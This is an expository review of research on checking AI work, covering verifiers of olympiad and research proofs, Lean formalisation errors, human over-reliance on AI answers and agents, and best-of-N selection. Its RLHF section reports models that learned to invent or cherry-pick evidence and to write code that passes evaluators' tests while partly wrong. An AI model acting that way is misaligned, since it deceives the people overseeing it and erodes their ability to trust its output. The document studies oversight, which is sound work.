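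The researchers divided the models that wrote solutions into an older, weaker group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42–50%. They then trained three models as judges, using three training methods for each. All nine judges trained on the weaker group's solutions were less accurate on the stronger group's. Retraining on the stronger group's solutions improved accuracy in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points.

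Unfamiliarity seems to explain part of the judges' loss of accuracy on stronger producers' solutions. Of the nine judges trained on the stronger group's solutions, eight were less accurate on the weaker group's than on the stronger group's. If the loss arose only because stronger producers make subtler errors, these judges should have found the weaker group's solutions easier. Unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain all of the loss, because accuracy generally fell more when judges moved from weak producers to strong ones than the other way round.

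Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on new solutions to questions from their training and on solutions to questions they hadn't seen. Nearly all the judges did worse on the unseen questions, and the largest model had the biggest drops. But the unseen questions came from the same collection, so they weren't a new kind of problem. A judge that has trained on a question may also remember its answer and check solutions against it, so the drop may reflect the absence of a remembered answer rather than the effect of novelty.

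A judge can do worse in an unfamiliar format even when the task is the same. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested judges of images and text on comparisons between two candidates, a format absent from their training. A judge trained to imitate example judgments did much worse in the new format. One trained by reinforcement learning handled the new format better, with 82% accuracy on safety questions but only 61% on whether an image matched its description, where guessing would give about 50%.

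## Checking AI-written mathematical proofs

Many of the language-model judges in Zhou and colleagues' experiments seem to have compared a solution's final answer with their own. That doesn't work for a proof, because the problem already states the conclusion and every attempt ends with it. The evaluator has to check whether each step follows from the assumptions, earlier steps or known results.

Even when a problem asks for a final answer, getting it right doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. Similarly, a model looking for the largest possible value of some quantity may guess it correctly from small cases but give a faulty argument that nothing larger is possible.

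### Step-by-step grading of olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models check proofs one step at a time. It used 80 problems from recent contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote step-by-step solutions. The final set had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. Fifty-two graders, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent more than 500 hours marking every step.

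The graders marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, skipped a case, misused a theorem or relied on an earlier wrong step. By this standard, 58% of the steps were right, but only about a fifth of the solutions had no wrong steps. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models judge the same solutions. The table shows six of them.

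| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Flawed solutions rejected | First wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 94% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 91% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 80% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 59% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 20% | 12% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 16% | 1% |

The weaker verifiers failed by approving nearly every step. The stronger ones were better at rejecting flawed proofs than at locating the flaw. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed solutions but identified the first wrong step in only 63% of them.

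Some of the missed errors were gaps in the argument. The verifier Seed-OSS-36B approved a step in which Gemini had proved a claim for a single input and then treated it as true in general. It also approved a proof by cases that left out a case. AI reviewers of scientific papers had similar trouble noticing what was missing.

Some verifiers are models trained specifically to score steps. One of these, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, had scored 78.3 on an older benchmark called ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. On the same task here, it scored 37.3. (The score combines the verifier's success on flawed and sound solutions and gives more weight to whichever is lower.)

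Harder problems may explain some of the drop, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of difficulty because the benchmarks also differ in other ways. The solutions in ProcessBench came from weaker models, whose errors are usually easier to catch. About a tenth of ProcessBench is open-ended, compared with more than three-quarters of Hard2Verify. Verifiers of this type learn to estimate whether a step could lead to the right final answer, which helps little when the task is to prove something.

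Verifiers did better with more reasoning. On a scale like the one above, gpt-oss-120B's score for judging steps rose from 61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest. But majority votes among up to 16 quick judgments from the smaller gpt-oss-20B were hardly better than a single one.

Another way to combine judgments is to reject a step if any one of them is negative. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, did this with eight runs of the newer GPT-5.4 mini and caught about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. This method also produces more false alarms, since each extra run can add rejections but never remove them.

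### Comparing solving with checking

Pandit and colleagues also asked whether checking a proof is easier than writing one. For each problem, they compared the share of steps a model got right with the share of those same steps it later judged correctly. All three models did better at judging on nearly every problem. The researchers took this as a hopeful sign that verifiers may not need to be as capable as the models they check.

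This comparison strongly favours checking. A verifier that approves every step without reading it judges only the right steps correctly, so its score for judging equals the producer's score for solving. A verifier that catches just a few errors beats that score if it raises even fewer false alarms. Across the whole benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B judged about 61% of the steps correctly, slightly more than the 58% that were right, even though it caught only a tenth of the wrong ones.

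The grading rule adds to the verifier's advantage. An early mistake makes every step that depends on it wrong, which can ruin the producer's score, but a verifier that notices the mistake can judge all those steps correctly.

Comparing each verifier with guessing is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an entirely correct solution only 6% of the time, but it accepted 98% of the correct solutions and rejected 59% of the flawed ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 78%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. So a model can recognise some flaws in proofs of theorems that it would usually fail to prove. But much of its success came from judging its own relatively weak solutions, and it did poorly at detecting errors by GPT-5 and Gemini.

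### Research-level proofs

Research problems are harder to grade than contest problems because few people know the subject and there may be no official solution. The First Proof project avoids the second problem by using questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research but whose proofs they have not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) covers a round that ran from March to June 2026. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), four AI systems attempted ten problems and produced 39 submissions, and at least two specialist referees reported on each submission. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026).

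Barkallah and colleagues used 16 of these proofs, 13 of them flawed, to test AI verifiers. That proportion isn't the error rate for the whole round, because they had left out one system whose proofs contained many errors and kept only proofs that all the referees judged essentially flawless or all judged to need major revisions. One of the flawed proofs gave no calculation or argument for its claim that a relation reversed in the way the theorem required.

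The test left out borderline proofs, which should have made it easier, but GPT-5.5 still found only 54% of the 24 errors the referees had reported. About a quarter of the problems it reported didn't match any of those errors.

Barkallah and colleagues then tried their own method, in which a model rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and checks them separately. This reduces how much the verifier has to consider at once, which should help it catch errors that depend on distant parts of the proof. The method found 66% of the errors, about three more than GPT-5.5 found alone. The set is small, the researchers were testing their own tool, and one of them, Mohammed Abouzaid, also helped write the First Proof report.

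They found a bigger gap between contest and research mathematics when they tested GPT-5.4 mini on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even with eight runs combined, the model missed about 40% of the known errors, compared with about 10% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. Length and complexity probably contributed, but the authors had also missed these errors before posting the papers.

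AI systems have become better at writing research proofs. In First Proof's third round, released in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed on seven of ten problems and a system called ProofCouncil on nine. *From Solvers to Research* cautions against combining the two rounds into a single success rate, because the problems and scoring rules changed. A proof could pass with small errors if they were easy to correct.

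Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, ran the same verifiers on contest and research proofs. Their tool, OSVerify, uses one model to look for errors in the whole proof and in smaller pieces of it. Another model then decides whether each suspected error is real and serious. The researchers used weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the verifier. They adjusted each verifier to reject at most 5% of the sound proofs and measured the share of flawed proofs it rejected.

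| Verifier | Putnam contest | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, repeated votes | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with extra training | 90% | 83% | 62% |
| gpt-5-mini, repeated votes | 58% | 83% | 43% |
| gpt-5-mini, OSVerify | 83% | 86% | 60% |

Every verifier caught a smaller share of the flaws in the research proofs than in any other set. The sets may differ in other ways, and they are small. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that the First Proof set has 35 sound proofs, so the 5% limit allows only one false alarm.

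A lower detection rate quickly adds to experts' work when sound proofs are rare. With *f*, *D* and *R* as before, the number of accepted proofs that experts have to read for each sound one is

1 + *f*(1 − *D*) / [(1 − *f*)*R*].

If one candidate proof in 100 is sound and the verifier accepts 95% of sound proofs, experts who check the accepted proofs will read about 17 for each sound one when the verifier rejects 85% of flawed proofs, and about 45 when it rejects 58%.

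### AI graders and human verdicts

*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan et al., 2026) compared AI graders with human evaluators on 137 AI-assisted proofs that participants submitted for eight number theory problems. The AI graders were Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The human evaluators judged 54 of the proofs correct.

On average, the AI graders passed about 12% of the flawed proofs and failed to recognise 28% of the correct ones. When Sorani and colleagues also gave them summaries of each submission and the results of automatic checks on its code, the graders became stricter. They passed 8% of the flawed proofs but failed to recognise 36% of the correct ones, and their overall agreement with people fell slightly.

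The graders were more lenient with the code that accompanied most of the proofs, passing about 30% of the flawed code. The extra information reduced this to 15%. The graders again failed to notice what was missing, since most of the code they wrongly passed was incomplete. For example, some of it verified only part of the argument.

Human error may have affected these figures, since only one person evaluated each part of a submission. The evaluators also read AI-generated summaries and consulted an AI assistant, which may have brought their verdicts closer to the AI graders'.

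### Proofs of unsolved problems

An, Ye and colleagues (2026) reported in *QED* that the verifier in their proof-generating system accepted no flawed proofs. Mathematicians gave the system 18 research projects for which they knew of no solution. In the runs that used GPT-5.5, the system produced 214 candidate proofs and the verifier accepted 17. The same mathematicians reviewed all 17 and found them correct.

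The verifier looks for errors that An and colleagues had seen in earlier AI proofs. Models sometimes proved an easier theorem than the one requested, cited results that didn't exist, or called the hardest step obvious. QED therefore compares the theorem with the original problem word for word, checks each citation and requires the prover to write out the hardest steps in full. A proof in this form may be much easier to check than an ordinary one.

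The result is encouraging but less conclusive than it looks. Even if 10% of the proofs the verifier accepts were flawed, 17 accepted proofs would all be sound about one time in six. The system revises rejected proofs and tries again, so many of the rejected candidates may have been early drafts with obvious gaps. Experts would also have to read the 197 rejected candidates to measure the recognition rate. An and colleagues were evaluating their own system, and one of the experts co-wrote a paper on AI-generated proofs with An.

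AI review has been less reliable elsewhere. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with GPT-6 Astra on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming progress on a major problem, and found a mistake in every one. Liu, who helped develop the tool, reports that OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes and that experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after revision, so the reviewers had accepted faulty proofs of true results.

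Liu also describes OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October 2026, about half of which nobody had verified. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised another 14. Since OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 papers it examined, many of the other manuscripts probably contain some too. But those 11 were on especially prominent problems, and papers on more ordinary problems might have fewer mistakes.

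In another of Liu's examples, twelve rounds of review with three AI systems found no errors in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 55 years. OSVerify then found an error. This suggests that a different way of searching can help more than repeated reviews. But the tool's developers selected these examples, which don't show how many errors OSVerify missed or how many correct steps it flagged.

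### A human audit

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced on August 1. None of the assessments contained a confirmed serious error in a main result that still stood at the time of the audit.

A reviewer can find no error in a proof without having verified it. Two reviewers of the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture found no mistakes, but one wanted major revisions because several passages were too compressed to check, while the other wanted only minor ones. Some of the other reviewers checked the structure of an argument or its main constants without working through every calculation, and three chapters had only one assessment.

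The audit also found a false alarm, in which a reviewer of the chapter on quantum games objected that a key condition was backwards. In the original, a bar over a symbol marked the probability as that of failure, but the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so it looked like the probability of success. The objection was correct for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the original.

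Sienicki and Sienicki organised the project and wrote some of the assessments, including the mistaken one, so they weren't independent auditors. Later research separately supports some of the results. For example, one paper proved a stronger version of one of OpenAI's theorems, which helps confirm the theorem but doesn't show that every step of OpenAI's proof is right.

### Machine-checked proofs

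OpenAI had also published Lean versions of its ten August results. Lean's kernel checks every step of a formal proof, which removes human error about the steps, however many there are. Liu reports that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Claude found in November 2026, has about 17 million lines. Nobody could check that many lines by reading them, but people only need to check that the formal statement, its definitions and any added assumptions match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

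The complexity of the proof then matters much less than the complexity of the statement. Novelty can still cause problems, because unfamiliar objects may need new definitions. Many standard objects already have definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which many people have used and tested. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 Lean statements from Google DeepMind and others, needed 251 files of material that Mathlib lacked.

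A file that Lean accepts may not contain a complete proof. Lean lets authors mark gaps with a placeholder or add unproved assumptions, both of which software can detect. In the Ramanujan Challenge, evaluators judged 58% of the Lean submissions without such gaps or assumptions to be correct, and none of those with them. Software can't as easily detect a proof of the wrong theorem. Evaluators examined four Lean submissions for one open conjecture, and two of them hadn't formalised the conjecture at all.

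### Errors in formal statements

Some faulty statements are impossible to prove, so they waste effort but don't lead anyone to accept a false result. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 such statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of contest problems. The causes included missing brackets and the wrong Mathlib functions.

*AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that survived several rounds of review by an AI agent. One used the area of a rectangle as an upper limit on the area under a curve, although the curve could rise above the rectangle. The agent kept failing to complete the proofs and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites. A person eventually found counterexamples to the statements.

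A statement that is true but easier than the original is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of it. The miniF2F review found statements that added helpful assumptions or covered only non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes similar errors in formal versions of Paul Erdős's problems, including mixed-up variables and rewordings that changed the problem. *Formal Conjectures* reports that its version of Erdős Problem 124 had an unintended assumption. The AI system Aristotle proved this version without using the assumption.

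*Formal Conjectures* reports 291 fixes to faulty statements, even though experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. At least 83% of the errors arose in translating an accurate informal statement into Lean. In other cases, the original text was wrong or incomplete. For example, people realised only after several attempts to formalise Erdős Problem 978 that the original question needed extra conditions. The 291 fixes don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many faulty statements remain.

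The project also looks for these errors by regularly having AI try to prove or disprove its statements. Most of the successes reveal a faulty statement instead of solving an open problem. This can happen even when few statements are faulty, if the faulty ones are much easier to settle. Suppose 40 of 1,000 statements are faulty, and an AI system settles half of those but only 1% of the rest. It will produce 20 results about faulty statements and about 10 about the intended problems. An unexpectedly easy proof of a famous conjecture is therefore a good reason to check the statement for errors.

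Writing the statement before anyone has a proof also helps, because the author can't adjust it to fit an argument. When OpenAI proved in September 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an external force, its Lean proof used the existing statement from *Formal Conjectures* with only technical changes. People still had to check whether that statement matched the original problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) noted in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that this check was unfinished later that month, and Liu reports that mathematicians have disputed the match.

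## People checking the work of AI systems

Most of the AI work that people check is less formal than a proof. It includes answers to questions, computer programs, and tasks that an AI agent does on the web. The AI system is often right, so a person who checks carefully usually finds no errors. It also writes fluently whether it is right or wrong, so people can no longer spot a weak argument by its clumsy wording. It works so quickly that people may have only minutes to check something that would take them hours to do. Each of these traits could make people miss more errors even if the work were no more complex.

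Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when a reasonable check would have exposed a mistake. One source is automation bias. Another is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. People who have just read a confident answer already have a belief about what is correct, so they tend to look for evidence that supports it when they check.

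### Questioning an AI about its answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. Each question had two possible answers and concerned contract law, evidence law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose subjects that few participants would know, and selected the questions so that the AI was right on exactly 75% of them.

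In one experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. They guessed first, questioned the model for a few minutes and then gave a final answer, without using the internet. The instructions suggested ways to expose mistakes, such as resetting the conversation and checking whether the model contradicted itself. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they began.

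Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from the AI. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 38% of the time (72 of 192 cases). The overall accuracy implies that they answered correctly about 82% of the time when the AI was right, so they rejected more right answers (about 100) than wrong ones (72).

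Even the 38% overstates how well people spotted errors. The researchers had recorded the AI's answers beforehand, but in 20 of the 72 cases the model supported the correct answer during the conversation, so the participant only had to agree with it. In 12 others, the participant learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules or seems to have chosen the right option by mistake. That leaves 40 cases, or 21% of the AI's wrong answers, in which people noticed a contradiction or worked out the answer from what the model told them.

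Participants who read arguments for both answers did better when the AI was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 other questions. Imitating one person, whose conversations were particularly long, raised the model's score from 75% to 85%. This was the best of 192 results, so luck may have contributed. Recchia and colleagues think the long exchanges mainly got the model to reconsider its answers, which may help less with newer models.

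An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had been more encouraging, because people who talked to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions, participants who had longer conversations were less likely to be right. Perhaps people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy could outperform either alone without anyone spotting the model's mistakes, but it would stop helping once the model could correctly answer every question the person could. Longer conversations could also have been linked to wrong answers because people asked more about harder questions.

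### Checking answers on the web

In the other experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They earned $17.50 per question, and those in a second wave also got $15 for each correct answer. Half the participants received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

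The freelancers with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert discover that the AI was wrong, so better guidance might have worked.

Participants became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong and even when participants could earn the bonus. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. If an explanation for a wrong answer contains five true statements and one false one, a person who checks only the true ones will become more confident in that answer.

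Another ten people researched the questions without seeing the AI's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, from 50% to 90%. The top scorer and the runner-up, at 88%, both beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Seeing the answers may have pulled everyone's scores towards the AI's accuracy, which would help people who are poor at research and hold back those who are good at it. But the group of ten was small and not randomly assigned.

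The two best scores also suggest that a non-expert with a search engine could answer most of the questions. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed by one word. In one recorded search, a participant looked up both words in a Lojban dictionary. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 72 recorded searches by the two best performers, but this didn't make its answers more accurate.

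### Errors in an agent's work

An AI agent that uses a web browser may take dozens of steps to complete a task, and an error in any of them can spoil the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied people checking Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that records its steps in text and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

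In the initial study, participants supervised three tasks at once. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none reached the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family did not live in Washington State (residency affects the price).

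These were small details in a long record, and participants complained that the record was repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. But the failure counts don't show that people are worse at checking complex tasks, because the agent may have made more errors on those tasks.

The researchers then tested three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short account with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong outputs as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the linked account and 65% with the checklist. The tasks also differed between summaries, which might explain the differences in accuracy. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

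For the final study, the researchers built a display that linked the checklist to the full record. Each participant checked four outputs with the old display and four with the new one, and half the outputs were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Sound outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
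| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when catching an error (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't report the counts of outputs caught and accepted, but their averages imply them. People caught the same number of errors with the new display as with the old one. They were slightly more accurate with the new display because they raised two fewer false alarms. They also found errors faster with it, but were more confident when they missed one.

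One likely reason is that the checklist relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick beside it. Participants also tended to check the parts with a clear answer, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. The study is too small to rule out a moderate effect on detection. Many participants also did the tasks themselves in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

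### Teachers checking an AI grader

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI system's work without varying its complexity, so their study, *EduPanel*, provides a useful baseline. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how much they agreed with each. In the instructions, the researchers warned that the AI could be wrong, but did not mention that they had changed 34 of its 120 scores by at least two points.

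The researchers analyzed 26 of the planted errors, excluding those that required outside knowledge or on which the experts had no clear consensus. Experts caught 44% of these errors and rejected 10% of the AI's roughly correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors when the score was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three, and 55% when it was off by four.

The experts missed more than half of the errors even though they had already scored the videos themselves. Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, and the experts' own scores typically varied by about one point, so they might have mistaken a two-point error for ordinary disagreement. If people catch 44% of the errors in complex AI work, that alone doesn't show that complexity made the errors hard to find.

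Catching an error also didn't always affect the final result, because experts seldom changed their own scores after seeing the AI's. They changed 21% of their scores where the researchers had planted an error and 17% where the AI was roughly correct.

The study also contains an example of missing expertise. A video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI grader identified the mistake.

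### Training on human approval

In these studies, people checked existing AI systems. But a system trained on people's approval may learn to produce the kinds of errors that people miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained to predict people's ratings, usually scores the system's outputs.

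The researchers used two small models with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. For the reading questions, they tried one reward based on people's ratings of similar arguments and another based on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because people who check programs tend to write simple tests.

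Afterwards, 35 people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6 points | 9 points | 14 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 43% → 59% | 41% → 48% | 31% → 46% |
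| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41% → 65% | 47% → 70% | Up 18 points |

The training barely improved the models' correctness. When the model answering reading questions was trained with the specific reward, people's verdicts became less accurate than chance. The reading model invented or cherry-picked evidence and made consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests even though it was partly wrong.

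Wen and colleagues used the same questions before and after training, so their results are strong evidence that AI work can become harder to judge even when the task doesn't get harder. The programming result might depend on complexity, since code that is harder to read may also be more complex, but the reading result doesn't in any obvious way. People with more time might have done better, and both models were far weaker than today's.

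Some later evidence suggests that errors become harder to notice as models improve. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models overlook files or produce unusable results, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that a reader can find only by combining several sources. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that the gaps in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are no longer about simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

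Stronger models' errors may be subtler even without training on human approval. Neither source compares the same model before and after such training or measures how many errors people miss.

### Grading by people who know the job

The people in most of these experiments had little time and were new to the task. Epoch AI's tests come closer to a manager reviewing an employee's work, because its staff graded models by hand on tasks from their own jobs. The first round, in October 2026, used 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues report that the top models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

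Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a November round of testing with six models. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. People who know the job can therefore find shortcomings that a high benchmark score doesn't show. The test doesn't measure how many flaws the graders missed.

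### Separating complexity from other causes

People missed many errors in these experiments, but none of the researchers varied complexity while keeping everything else the same.

| Work that people checked | What the researchers varied | Wrong work caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's answers on law, medicine and Lojban | Whether people first read arguments for both answers | 38% overall |
| A web agent's results | The display | 54% with either display |
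| AI grades of teaching videos | The size of the planted error | 29–55% |
| Answers to reading questions | Whether the model had trained on predicted approval | 53–59% before, 30–35% after |

**Rare errors.** Wrong work was common in these studies, so rarity doesn't explain the misses. The AI was wrong on 25% of the law, medicine and Lojban questions and half of the agent tasks, and the researchers altered 28% of the video grades. In everyday use, errors may be much rarer. Suppose a person objects to 44% of flawed items and 10% of sound ones, as in the teaching-video study. If 25% of the items are flawed, 59% of the objections will be right, but if 1% are flawed, only about 4% will be. Someone whose suspicions are almost always mistaken will probably start to ignore them and catch fewer errors.

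Checking also seems less worthwhile when errors are rare. A person who spends 20 minutes per item and catches 44% of flaws will find one about every three hours if 25% of items are flawed, but only one every 76 hours if 1% are. None of these studies varied how often the AI was wrong, so they can't show how much rarity reduces detection.

The most direct test of over-reliance is to compare people who see the AI's answer with people who judge the same question without it. Only the web-search experiment did this, with ten people in the group that worked alone. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. When the people were better, the combination did better than either alone. This suggests people need some ability of their own to know when to overrule an AI.

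To measure how much a lack of expertise contributes to missed errors, researchers would have to give the same AI errors to experts and non-experts. In the web-search experiment, people with experience in medicine, law or invented languages did no better overall than other participants, but there were few of them and their knowledge applied to only some of the questions. The teaching-video study is more informative because spotting the planted errors required no outside knowledge. The experts still missed 56% of them, so lack of subject knowledge can't be the only reason people miss errors in AI work.

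**Complexity.** Baum and colleagues' code review experiment is better evidence about complexity than any of these studies, but its reviewers were checking human-written code. Complexity may also increase over-reliance. Recchia and colleagues cite a review which found that automation bias gets worse when people have more to keep in mind. A person who can't follow a long piece of work may trust it, so it can be hard to tell whether complexity or over-reliance caused an error.

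An experiment could separate the effects of over-reliance, length and rarity by putting the same error in short and long pieces of work, then telling half the participants that a person wrote them and the other half that an AI did. If people missed the error more often in the long pieces only when they thought an AI had written them, over-reliance would be the likely cause. If they missed it more often in the long pieces regardless of the supposed author, the cause would probably be length. Repeating the experiment with errors in 2% and then 30% of the pieces would show how much more often people miss errors when errors are rare.

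## What this means for training and overseeing capable AI

Developers often let an evaluator choose the best of a model's many attempts, either as the final answer or as an example for further training. How much this helps depends on how closely the evaluator's scores track true quality, and *Proof-Carrying Cognition* proves a formula for the gain.

### The gain from choosing the best attempt

Suppose that quality and scores both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and measure each in standard deviations from its average. Write *ρ* for the correlation between them, which is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one who guesses. If the evaluator picks the highest-scoring of *N* independent attempts, then

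expected quality of the chosen attempt = *ρ* × expected maximum of *N* random draws.

The proof splits quality into *ρ* times the score and random variation unrelated to the score. Choosing the highest score leaves the random variation at its average of zero, so the whole gain comes from the *ρ* term.

The highest of 16 draws averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. An evaluator whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality therefore gains 1.41 standard deviations by choosing among 16 attempts, and one with a correlation of 0.4 gains 0.71. A perfect evaluator would gain more than 0.71 from three attempts.

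More attempts can make up for a poor evaluator, but the number needed rises steeply as the evaluator gets worse. To match what a perfect evaluator gains from 16 attempts, the evaluator with a correlation of 0.8 needs about 45, and the one with 0.4 needs more than 100,000. If evaluators catch fewer flaws as work becomes more complex, the correlation falls, and developers get less improvement from the same amount of computation.

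### When scores rise and the work gets worse

Under the formula, extra attempts never do harm as long as the correlation is positive, but they can if the evaluator has a weak point. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is worthless but has a feature that earns it the top score. A batch of 16 contains such an attempt only 1.6% of the time, so the evaluator usually chooses sensibly. A batch of 4,096 contains one 98% of the time, so the evaluator almost always picks a worthless attempt.

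*Proof-Carrying Cognition* reports this kind of decline in an experiment with short computer programs. One evaluator ran every program, while a cruder one judged programs by the operations they contained. A random program earned an average of 0.08 out of 1. Given 2,048 candidates, the evaluator that ran the programs picked ones that averaged 0.83. The cruder evaluator's picks improved as the number of candidates grew to about 512, then got worse, falling to 0.10 at 2,048, even though the scores it gave them kept rising.

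The decline doesn't always happen. In a richer programming language, a weak evaluator's choices levelled off, and a stronger evaluator's kept improving up to 4,096 candidates, the largest number tested.

Language-model judges declined less, though over a smaller range. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote dozens of solutions to each of 60 Python problems, and then Haiku and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the code without running it. Haiku's choices were 84% as good as choices based on real tests when there were two candidates, and 73% as good when there were 32. Sonnet's fell from 86% to 82%, a drop that could be due to chance.

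Haiku, the weaker judge, badly overrated some honest attempts. On 13% of the problems where the candidates differed in quality, it gave 0.8 or more to at least one solution that scored 0.2 or less on the tests. When the researchers instead asked the model for subtly wrong code, most of what it wrote was right. They found the worst cases by looking at the test results, so the judge wouldn't necessarily have chosen those solutions. But the cases show that ordinary variation between attempts can expose an evaluator's weak points, even when the producer isn't looking for them.

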